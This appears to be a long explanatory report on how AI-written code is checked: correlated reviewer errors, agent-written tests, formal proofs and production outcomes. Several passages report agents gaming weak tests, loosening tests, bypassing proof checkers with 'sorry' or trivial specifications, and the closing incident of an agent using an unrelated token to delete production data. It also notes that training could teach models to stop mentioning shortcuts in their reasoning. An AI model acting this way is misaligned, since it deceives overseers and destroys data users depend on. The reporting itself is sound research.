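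A model might also be too lenient towards code it wrote. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a bias when models judge open-ended answers, but whether it occurs in code review is an open question. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collects many cases of one AI system reviewing another's work, but the data don't identify the exact models or the true defects. It proposes an experiment in which models review equivalent changes whose authors are known to the researchers but hidden from the models, with names and formatting altered to disguise each author's style.

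### Why a second reviewer may add little

Even a reviewer with no such bias can fail to help if it overlooks the same things as the author. Suppose two checkers miss defects at rates m1 and m2. The chance that both miss a given defect is

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 when a miss by one checker doesn't change the probability that the other will miss the same defect, and 1 when they miss exactly the same defects.

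Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Out of 100 defects, four get past both when ρ is 0, 12 when ρ is 0.5, and 20 when ρ is 1, because the second checker then catches nothing the first missed. Fewer than four get past both when ρ is negative, because each checker then tends to catch what the other misses, and none do when ρ is −0.25.

Two checkers can have correlated misses without contact or shared training, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the 100 defects are easy and both checkers always catch them, while each checker independently misses a random 40% of the hard half. Each still misses 20 defects overall. But both miss 16% of the hard ones, which is eight defects instead of the four expected if their misses were uncorrelated, so ρ is 0.25.

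Shen and colleagues' results let us calculate ρ for two reviews by the same model. Opus accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches at medium effort and 25 at high effort. Two independent reviews with those rates would have had about 12 accepted patches in common, but these had 24, which gives a ρ of about 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.47 for Haiku. These figures probably overstate how much the reviews share blind spots, because sensible reviewers will tend to accept any correct patch that the stricter tests wrongly reject. Still, the result is discouraging for a team hoping that a second review by Opus would catch what the first missed.

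### Independently written programs, in 1986 and 2026

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

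Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

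*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. It used the same specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests, 27 never failed on the million further tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

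Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle will often contain them. When the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be enormous. An agent that makes this mistake when writing code might well miss it when reviewing code, although the experiment didn't test reviewing.

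Using different agent systems helped only modestly. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. One program's 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. Voting could not correct the common geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests. Monperrus, who wants several agents to approve each change, lists correlated failures between agents as an open research question.

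### Changing the context, the model or the kind of check

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to start the same model in a new session. The reviewer can't see the author's reasoning, so it can't be swayed by it, and it may catch a mistake the author made because an instruction had dropped out of a long history. But it still has the same knowledge and habits. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, each time from a fresh start, and no verdict changed. With only 20 patches, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%, but even so, asking the same reviewer again isn't an efficient way to find what it missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the author and reviewer come from one model family, the pair will miss nearly as much as either would alone.

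Using a model from another company should lower ρ, but studies outside programming suggest ρ may stay high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Those models are now old, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, so better models may not lower ρ.

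*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These shared errors weakened majority voting, so a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. In code review, a team could catch some bugs that a majority would miss by letting any reviewer block a change, if it could tolerate the false alarms.

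People's misses are less correlated with an AI reviewer's than another AI's are, which is a reason to keep some human review even if people miss more wrong changes. If an AI reviewer misses 45% of wrong changes, adding a second with the same miss rate and a ρ of 0.89 with the first lowers the share that gets past both only to 42%. Adding a person who misses 70% but has a ρ of 0.3 with the first lowers it to 38%. The 70% and the 0.3 are assumptions that would need measuring on real changes before anyone relied on this comparison. The person also costs several hundred times as much as the second AI reviewer.

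Using different kinds of checks is often a better way to lower ρ, because they fail for different reasons. In the Bun port, for example, a reviewing agent caught a memory error that the Rust compiler had accepted. Shen and colleagues cite research in which AI checkers that ran the code and those that only read it had complementary strengths and worked best together.

Using different kinds of checks doesn't help if they all start from the same misunderstanding. If a written request for the leap-year function leaves out the rule about years divisible by 100, the tests, the reviewing agent and the author may all accept the same wrong program. *The Specification as Quality Gate* similarly argues that reviewers given only the code can check whether it is consistent, but have no statement of what it was supposed to do.

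### Tests that agents write and translate

As in debugging, an agent that writes its own tests can carry a misunderstanding into them. To examine how good such tests are, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to write new ones.

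To score each test suite, they made up to 120 small changes to the program, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and counted how many made a test fail. In the leap-year function, a change might turn 400 into 401. Tests for 1900, 2023 and 2024 would still pass, but a test for 2000 would catch it. On average, the human-written suites caught 62.5% of the changes, Codex's caught 72.4%, Cursor's 77.6% and Claude Code's 81.8%.

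The agents' lead shrank as projects grew. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, the largest in the study, Codex did about as well as people. Some of the lead also came from the agents writing more tests. Each human-written test covered 8.5 lines of the program on average, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code. About 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed when the researchers replaced the functions with empty ones, so those tests weren't checking the functions. The same was true of 10.7% of the human-written tests.

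These scores are encouraging for refactoring, where a test only has to fail when the code's behavior changes. They are much weaker evidence about debugging, because the researchers planted the bugs after the agents had written the tests. A test written from the faulty leap-year function might expect 1900 to be a leap year, and so fail when the function is repaired correctly.

Pasternak and colleagues found this in Codex's working records. In 11.1% of 675 runs, Codex kept a test that used a faulty standard for correct behaviour. Sometimes it identified the program's behaviour as wrong but still wrote a test that treated it as correct. In other cases it loosened a test so much that it no longer checked what it was meant to. In more than half of the runs, the records show no attempt to measure which parts of the program the tests reached.

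Translated tests were weaker still. For 50 C++ projects that already had a Rust translation, the agents translated the human-written C++ tests into Rust. The average share of planted bugs caught fell only slightly, from 55.9% to between 48.9% and 51.4%, but results varied widely between projects. In 55% of the projects, the translated tests caught fewer bugs than the originals, and in the worst case they lost nearly 70% of their ability to catch bugs. The three agents' suites scored similarly on most projects, so having a second agent translate the tests would often leave the same gaps.

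Tests that an agent wrote from scratch for the Rust program usually caught at least as many planted bugs as the translated tests. But the new tests could record a translation error as correct behavior, which translating the old tests is meant to prevent. A team could find out what the translated tests miss by running them against deliberately broken copies of the program, as Anthropic advises for rewritten tests.

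### When agents exploit a weak check

Besides sharing honest misunderstandings, agents also exploit weak tests, and training can reward them for it. StrongDM's agents, for example, wrote code that just returned "true". Kadam's review of 628 studies found the same pattern with measures of code quality. Some fixes satisfied an automatic analyser but not human reviewers, and some models trained on a single score learned to produce trivial code.

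Adding a second automatic check doesn't always prevent this. Kadam's experiment with an analyser's warnings also used public tests to stop the revisions from breaking anything, but on one benchmark the share of programs that passed the full tests still fell by up to 9.94 percentage points. That benchmark is old and probably contaminated, and no such loss appeared on newer programming contests.

One way to detect shortcuts is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may describe them openly. Training could make this evidence unreliable.

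A company that trains its own coding agents can have a reviewer read their reasoning and safely reject a change when the agent admits to a shortcut. But if the company then trains the agents on those rejections, an agent can score better either by avoiding shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it learns to stop mentioning them, later reviewers will have less evidence of shortcuts.

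## What machine-checked proof can guarantee

Tests and reviewing agents can both accept a wrong program, and an agent trained against them can learn which wrong programs they accept. Formal verification relies on a proof. Someone writes a formal specification, which states in a precise language what the program must do. A person or an agent then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification on every input. A checker, which can be quite small, accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

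Testing samples inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them by reasoning about kinds of input. For example, the three-line and one-line leap-year functions agree on every year, because each year belongs to one of three groups:

- If the year divides by 400, the three-line version returns true. The year also divides by 4, so the one-line version returns true as well.
- If it divides by 100 but not by 400, the three-line version returns false. The bracket in the one-line version is false too, so that version also returns false.
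- If it doesn't divide by 100, it can't divide by 400 either, and both versions return whether it divides by 4.

A checker would require smaller steps, such as a proof that any number divisible by 400 is also divisible by 4, but the argument would be the same.

The tools that come up most often are Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write conditions beside the code and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. A person or an agent writes the proof, and a small core called the kernel checks it. Several recent projects use Rocq, an older proof assistant that resembles Lean.

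### A sorting function that returns nothing

Here is a sorting function in Dafny. Its specification is the line that starts with `ensures`, which requires that no number in the output `b` be larger than a number that comes after it:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

The function returns an empty list whatever it receives. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts it, and rightly. The mistake is in the specification, which doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. One more line adds that:

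```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. Returning an empty list now fails for every input except an empty one. A proof of both conditions also rules out a function that drops a repeated number, turning [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], or that returns [1, 1, 2] instead. Dafny checks by default that the function finishes and never reads past the end of a list. For whole numbers, the two conditions allow only one output for each input.

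The conditions allow more than one result if the list holds customer records sorted by surname. Two customers called Smith could come out in either order, but a clerk who had already sorted the list by date might expect the Smiths to stay in date order. The conditions don't limit the running time either. A function that tried every possible order until it found a sorted one would satisfy them, even though 13 numbers can be arranged in more than six billion ways.

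Anyone who trusts the checker can read the two `ensures` lines and skip the code, which might be 300 lines long. How much reading this saves depends on the length of the specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proof the agents wrote, but to accept the result, people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves.

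Reading a specification takes skill, but it may still be easier than checking a proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* notes that auditing a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. The company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, and easier still once Claude had put the paper's English theorems next to the Lean versions.

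### How often models succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models can write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. It tested nine models, usually allowing five attempts. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

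The researchers had to stop the models from bypassing the checker. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and the other two languages have similar commands. A model could also weaken a condition to `ensures true`, which any program satisfies. Automatic checks can catch both tricks, but not a specification that was weak from the start. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications translated badly from another language.

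Scores have since risen sharply. On Verina, one of the Lean collections in that study, at least one of the nine models solved 25% of 189 tasks. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports Verina scores of 100% for the company's own system and 96.8% for Harmonic's Aristotle. Verina includes several kinds of task, so some of the rise may come from a change in task. On VeriSoftBench, which covers real software, the company reports 94% for its own system, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

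Agents have also completed much larger proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that Claude Code, with human review, verified more than thirty published algorithms. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small operating system with a core of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Agents helped to write the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

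The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of program. The proof of seL4, which people wrote, has about 23. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the figure at 8 for the C compiler CompCert. The xv6 proof goes down to the bytes of the compiled program and a model of the hardware, so there was more to prove. A long proof is no less trustworthy than a short one, since a machine checks it, but it takes more work to produce and to redo when the program changes.

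A much larger example comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to checking it.

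But Claude didn't have to work out what to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement for more than a century, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published a formal version of it. Some software also has an agreed specification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that the company's code correctly implements published standards such as SHA-3. But the rules for a payroll system are spread over tax law, employment contracts and the habits of the people who run it, and somebody has to turn them into a specification before an agent can prove anything about them.

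### Refactoring and translation: the old program as specification

A team that already has a working program can avoid much of that work by asking for a proof that the new version always gives the same results. No tool can decide this for every pair of programs, but an agent can look for a proof for a particular pair. If it doesn't find one, the team can keep the old code.

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make Lean functions faster and prove that the results hadn't changed. The agents succeeded on 156 of the 189 functions in Verina. One function tried every way of picking numbers from a list, so its running time could double with each extra number. The agent replaced it with one that stores intermediate results in a table, and proved the two equal. Most gains were much smaller, with a median speed-up of about 12%.

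Ye and colleagues also tried 17 real applications. Few applications are written in Lean, so agents first translated these from C, C++, Go and Rust, and then made 92 proved improvements. The proofs relate each new Lean function to the one it replaced. Only differential testing checks the Lean versions against the original programs, so a translation mistake could go undetected even if every proof is valid.

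These agents were improving speed, which a computer can measure. When the goal is better structure, a proof can establish only that the code's behaviour is unchanged. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had agents write formal specifications for the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The agents failed on 22 because the developers' changes had no effect that such a specification could describe. In most of these, the developers had only renamed or moved code.

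*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) points out that refactoring can also break a proof written for the old code, even if the code's behaviour stays the same. An agent then has to repair the proof as well as the program.

An equivalence proof for translated code has to relate two languages that represent data differently. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) compile the C and Rust programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both can produce. An agent then proves in Rocq that anything the Rust program can do, the C program could also have done. Where the two programs store the same data differently, the proof relates both forms to one abstract value, such as a list.

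The researchers tried this on language models' translations of 519 C programs. The agents proved 486 translations correct and found three wrong, giving an input that exposes the fault in each. Two earlier tools had missed all three. The agents reached no verdict on the other 30, or 6%. On average, each program cost $2.91 and took 23 minutes.

These were mostly small benchmark programs, each with a single function for outside callers, though Kim and colleagues also report a case study on a small image library. Their definition of correctness may also surprise users, because it allows the Rust program to do anything on an input that makes the C program do something undefined. The proof therefore doesn't protect users who depend on how their old compiler happened to handle such inputs.

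A similar approach works for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. *Heimdall* (2026) translates them from C to Rust and accepts a translation only if a formal check shows that it is equivalent to the original. It notes that most other translation systems still rely on tests or fuzzing.

Proof can expose mistakes that random tests miss. The Java century function that used `/` matched the Python version in a million comparisons on years from 1 to 3000, but an attempt to prove the two equal would fail at year 0. The team could then correct the Java, or add the condition that years start at 1 and prove the two equal for those years.

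Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that translation also solves the problem of scale, because human effort would stay constant as the amount of code grows. People would write one rule for generating specifications, such as "the new program gives the same results as the old one", and agents could apply it to any number of programs. This is convincing when a single rule fits every program, but less so when only some programs have users who depend on the exact wording of error messages, because somebody then has to decide program by program which differences matter.

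### Debugging: when nobody wrote down the intended behaviour

The old program can't be the specification for a bug fix, since it contains the bug. Often the bug exists because nobody had stated what the program should do in that case. The user's complaint isn't a specification either. If an agent turns the complaint about 1900 into a requirement that the function return false for 1900, it can prove Fix A correct by that requirement.

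Ma and colleagues measured how much a good specification would help. For each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, agents built a formal specification, a corrected version of the code that provably meets it, and a faulty version that doesn't. In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the plot's limits. The specification requires every point to lie inside a box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would satisfy the specification, much as the empty list did for the sorting function.

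They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help:

| What the model had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved, by the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

The second and fourth figures are averages over three verification tools. A correct specification removed two-thirds of the failures, and only part of that gain came from identifying where to make the change. A specification that the model wrote for itself made no difference.

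When Ma and colleagues audited model-written specifications separately, only 56% passed. Those that failed were usually correct about the functions they covered but omitted others that the fix needed. For example, a specification might say how astropy should read a new file format but not how it should write one. A program can be proved to meet such a specification and still solve only part of the user's problem.

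The audit rejected 92% of the specifications from attempts that failed to resolve the issue and 51% of those from attempts that succeeded. The auditors were themselves language models, so these figures are estimates.

The study also shows how much the ordinary tests miss. Auditors looked for inputs on which a passing patch from the unaided model behaved differently from the developers' fix. Counting the patches that did as failures lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as about a quarter of the passing patches, but it is nearly a third of them. As in earlier audits, some of those differences may not be errors.

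A team with a new bug couldn't expect to reach 95.1%, because the agents that wrote the correct specifications could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests, which the team wouldn't have. The result does suggest that half an hour spent stating exactly what the program should do may prevent more wrong fixes than the same time spent reading the patch, though nobody in this study compared the two.

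### Where the guarantee stops

One way around the shortage of specifications is to prove a property that every program should have, such as never crashing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced in a project with the company Theorem. Many libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the library. The project turned each harness into a formal claim that the compiled program does not crash on any input under 64 MB, and Claude wrote the proof in Rocq. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the claim for the patched version. It found hundreds of bugs, including some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes.

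Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way, so the proof covers only that use. In their invented example, a library reads data in pieces, and a program requests 40 bytes and then another 40 from a total of 64. Only 24 bytes remain for the second request, but the library checks it against the total of 64, allows it, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. The harness reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is valid even though the bug remains.

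Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls to a library, and have published them for 29 libraries. A proof about one of these harnesses would cover every program that uses the library properly. Such proofs are harder because the sequence of calls can be of any length, and because someone has to establish which sequences the library permits. Lim and colleagues had agents work out the permitted sequences from the code and documentation, then checked the results by hand.

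A proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. This includes the specification, the checker and the description of the machine, all of which can contain errors. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the standard description of its processor. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean that made its checking unsound, and advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Defenders of Lean can reply that several people have written independent checkers for it, and a false proof would have to get past each of them. Programmers can also examine a small checker far more closely than a million lines of application code.

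The machine in the description may also differ from the one people use. The proofs about the 123 libraries cover versions compiled for RISC-V processors with extra error checks, running one task at a time. Most phones and servers use other processors, so their users run different compiled code. The Signal proofs are closer to real use because they cover unmodified code for the ARM processors found in most phones.

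Concurrent programs are hard to test and to prove correct because their parts can interleave in a huge number of ways. Agents are making progress on these proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a coding agent completed all the proofs in Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and the xv6 proof covers a concurrent kernel. Both projects built on methods that specialists had developed over many years, so they don't show that an agent could verify an ordinary company's server.

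Proof is more firmly limited when a program relies on outside services. Ye and colleagues left out functions that read files or call other software, because Lean has no definition of what those operations do. A payroll team could prove that its program pays the right amount if the bank's service behaves as documented, but not that the service will do so. Large parts of a program may also be impractical to prove directly. According to Lean's website, Amazon proves security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, and uses differential testing to compare that model with the production code.

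A proof that a program's results are correct doesn't cover its speed, and an agent optimising for speed can exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet the tests still passed. Requiring a proof would have prevented this only if someone had specified that the database must keep users' data.

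Lorica also makes the opposite argument, drawing on a conversation with de Moura. Once a specification fixes the behaviour, an agent can try bold changes for speed, because the checker will reject any that alter the results. Proof could therefore make development faster as well as safer.

Advocates of verification disagree about how much AI-written proofs would solve. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that writing proofs was the slow and difficult part, so verification can spread now that AI does it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for another verification company, are more cautious in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They discuss a report by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, that Claude, given a couple of short prompts, described a program in formal terms and produced 16 pull requests with fixes. They agree that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show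 that the program is now correct, since Claude chose both the description and the properties to check.

The cost of a proof is already low for small programs. Kim and colleagues' proofs cost an average of $2.91, far less than an hour of a programmer's time. For a large system that changes many times a day, the cost will depend on how much of the old proof an agent can reuse after each change. Lim and colleagues list both the cost of generating proofs and their reuse among the unsolved problems.

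## What happens when agents' changes reach production

Few programs are proven correct, so teams usually learn how good an agent's changes were from what happens in production. Most companies keep their production records private, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized customer-support software company that shared its records.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

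In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

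Other changes at the company contributed to the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Human review didn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

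As human reviewers did less at the company, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly as a share of pull requests. If reviewers had been stopping many serious mistakes, that share should have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage.

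A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change. Many teams write a new fix instead, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI does because it considers that corrections take little effort. The patch that gave away the sofa would count as a success until someone checked the accounts. A revert rate also counts a misspelt button and a day-long outage equally.

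The number of failures can grow even when their share of changes does not. In estimates by He and colleagues, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the company was undoing more changes even though reverts made up a smaller share of pull requests. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6 times. These may have fixed old faults that nobody had had time for or new ones that agents had introduced, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell the two apart.

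### Agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source projects let researchers follow individual changes for months and see which ones are accepted, but acceptance depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among the projects with the highest earlier merge rates, 97% of the merged fixes from Codex had no third-party review.

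Whether projects accept an agent's change also depends on the task. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged most of the agents' typo corrections, dependency updates and documentation changes, but a smaller share of their new functions. A rejection usually doesn't mean that someone found a bug. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), bugs and broken compatibility explained only 1.1% of rejections, while 5.4% were changes that contributors had submitted just to run the automatic checks.

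Outcomes after the merge are more informative, although researchers measure them in very different ways. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts within 90 days of a merge and reported rates of 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Kraishan counted any commit that mentioned a revert in its message and touched the pull request's most-changed file, so some of these commits probably undid somebody else's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a revert rate of 1.1% for Claude Code's commits, about a third below the human rate in the same projects, whereas Kraishan's rate for Claude Code is 10.5%. A company that compares its own revert rate with a published one therefore needs to check how the researchers counted reverts.

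Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for a year. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but more of the changes to agents' lines were repairs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After allowing for differences between projects and kinds of file, Xia and Miller estimate that agents' code needed corrective work at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval: 5% to 112%).

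That result depends on how later commits are classified as bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects and found the extra corrective work with some classification methods but not with others. Rules that look for words such as "fix" agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with those labels about as well as two people agree with each other.

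Rahman and colleagues also show how easy it is to overstate the certainty of such results. A single commit may rewrite thousands of lines in one project, so counting each line as separate evidence makes a chance event look like a pattern. When they treated lines as independent, later commits changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions of their analysis. This result held in only 3 of the 22 when they accounted for lines in the same project changing together.

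Xia and Miller found that later commits changed agents' lines more often, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. This relative rate was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged without review. The finding is weak support for human review because the link was barely statistically significant, the measure included all changes and not just repairs, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

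Agents and people differ more clearly in how much code they duplicate. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) scored how closely new code repeated code elsewhere, and agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's. The harm from duplication comes after the merge. If an agent copies a faulty price calculation into five places, someone later has to find and correct all five. Some of what agents add is soon removed. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that when projects removed functions and other named items, those added by agents had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 for those added by people.

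Other faults stay for months. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic analysers on 302,579 AI-written commits and found that 22.7% of the problems those commits introduced were still in the projects' latest versions. Nearly 90% of the problems were matters of style or structure, but some broke the program. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used a nonexistent variable, `cache`. The program would crash whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Liu and colleagues didn't measure human commits in the same way, so we can't tell from their figures whether people leave fewer such problems behind.

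Most of these changes date from 2025, and agents have improved since. The studies also can't fully separate an agent's skill from the tasks people chose to give it.

### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Security tests give much higher failure rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. The rate also varied by task, reaching 87% for prompts about integer arithmetic, where an overflow can defeat a safety check.

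Tests that attack working programs are harder to dismiss. Kadam describes BaxBench, in which researchers run real exploits against model-written server programs. The exploits succeed on about half of the programs that otherwise work as requested. In SusVibes, which draws its tasks from real projects, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

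These rates can't show that agents write less secure code than people, because few benchmarks give the same tasks to human programmers, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out. Comparisons from real projects give smaller and conflicting differences. Xia and Miller found that agents' code triggered 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, partly because agents less often wrote passwords into the code. But Kraishan searched only for text patterns from eight families of flaw, and the rates per line were nearly the same for agents and people. Both studies counted warnings, many of which an attacker couldn't exploit.

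Even a small increase in warnings per line matters when the amount of code grows. A team that writes twice as much code with 1.14 times as many warnings per line adds about 2.3 times as many warnings.

Surveys and vendors' stories add little evidence. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them outages. That figure counts organisations that had only one such outage, and it isn't compared with outages from human code. Fortune (2026) quotes an executive of CodeRabbit on an AI-written change that looked valid but would have crashed a production database if someone hadn't caught the mistake. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits from such stories.

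### Two incidents in which agents deleted things

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the volume, which held the production data.

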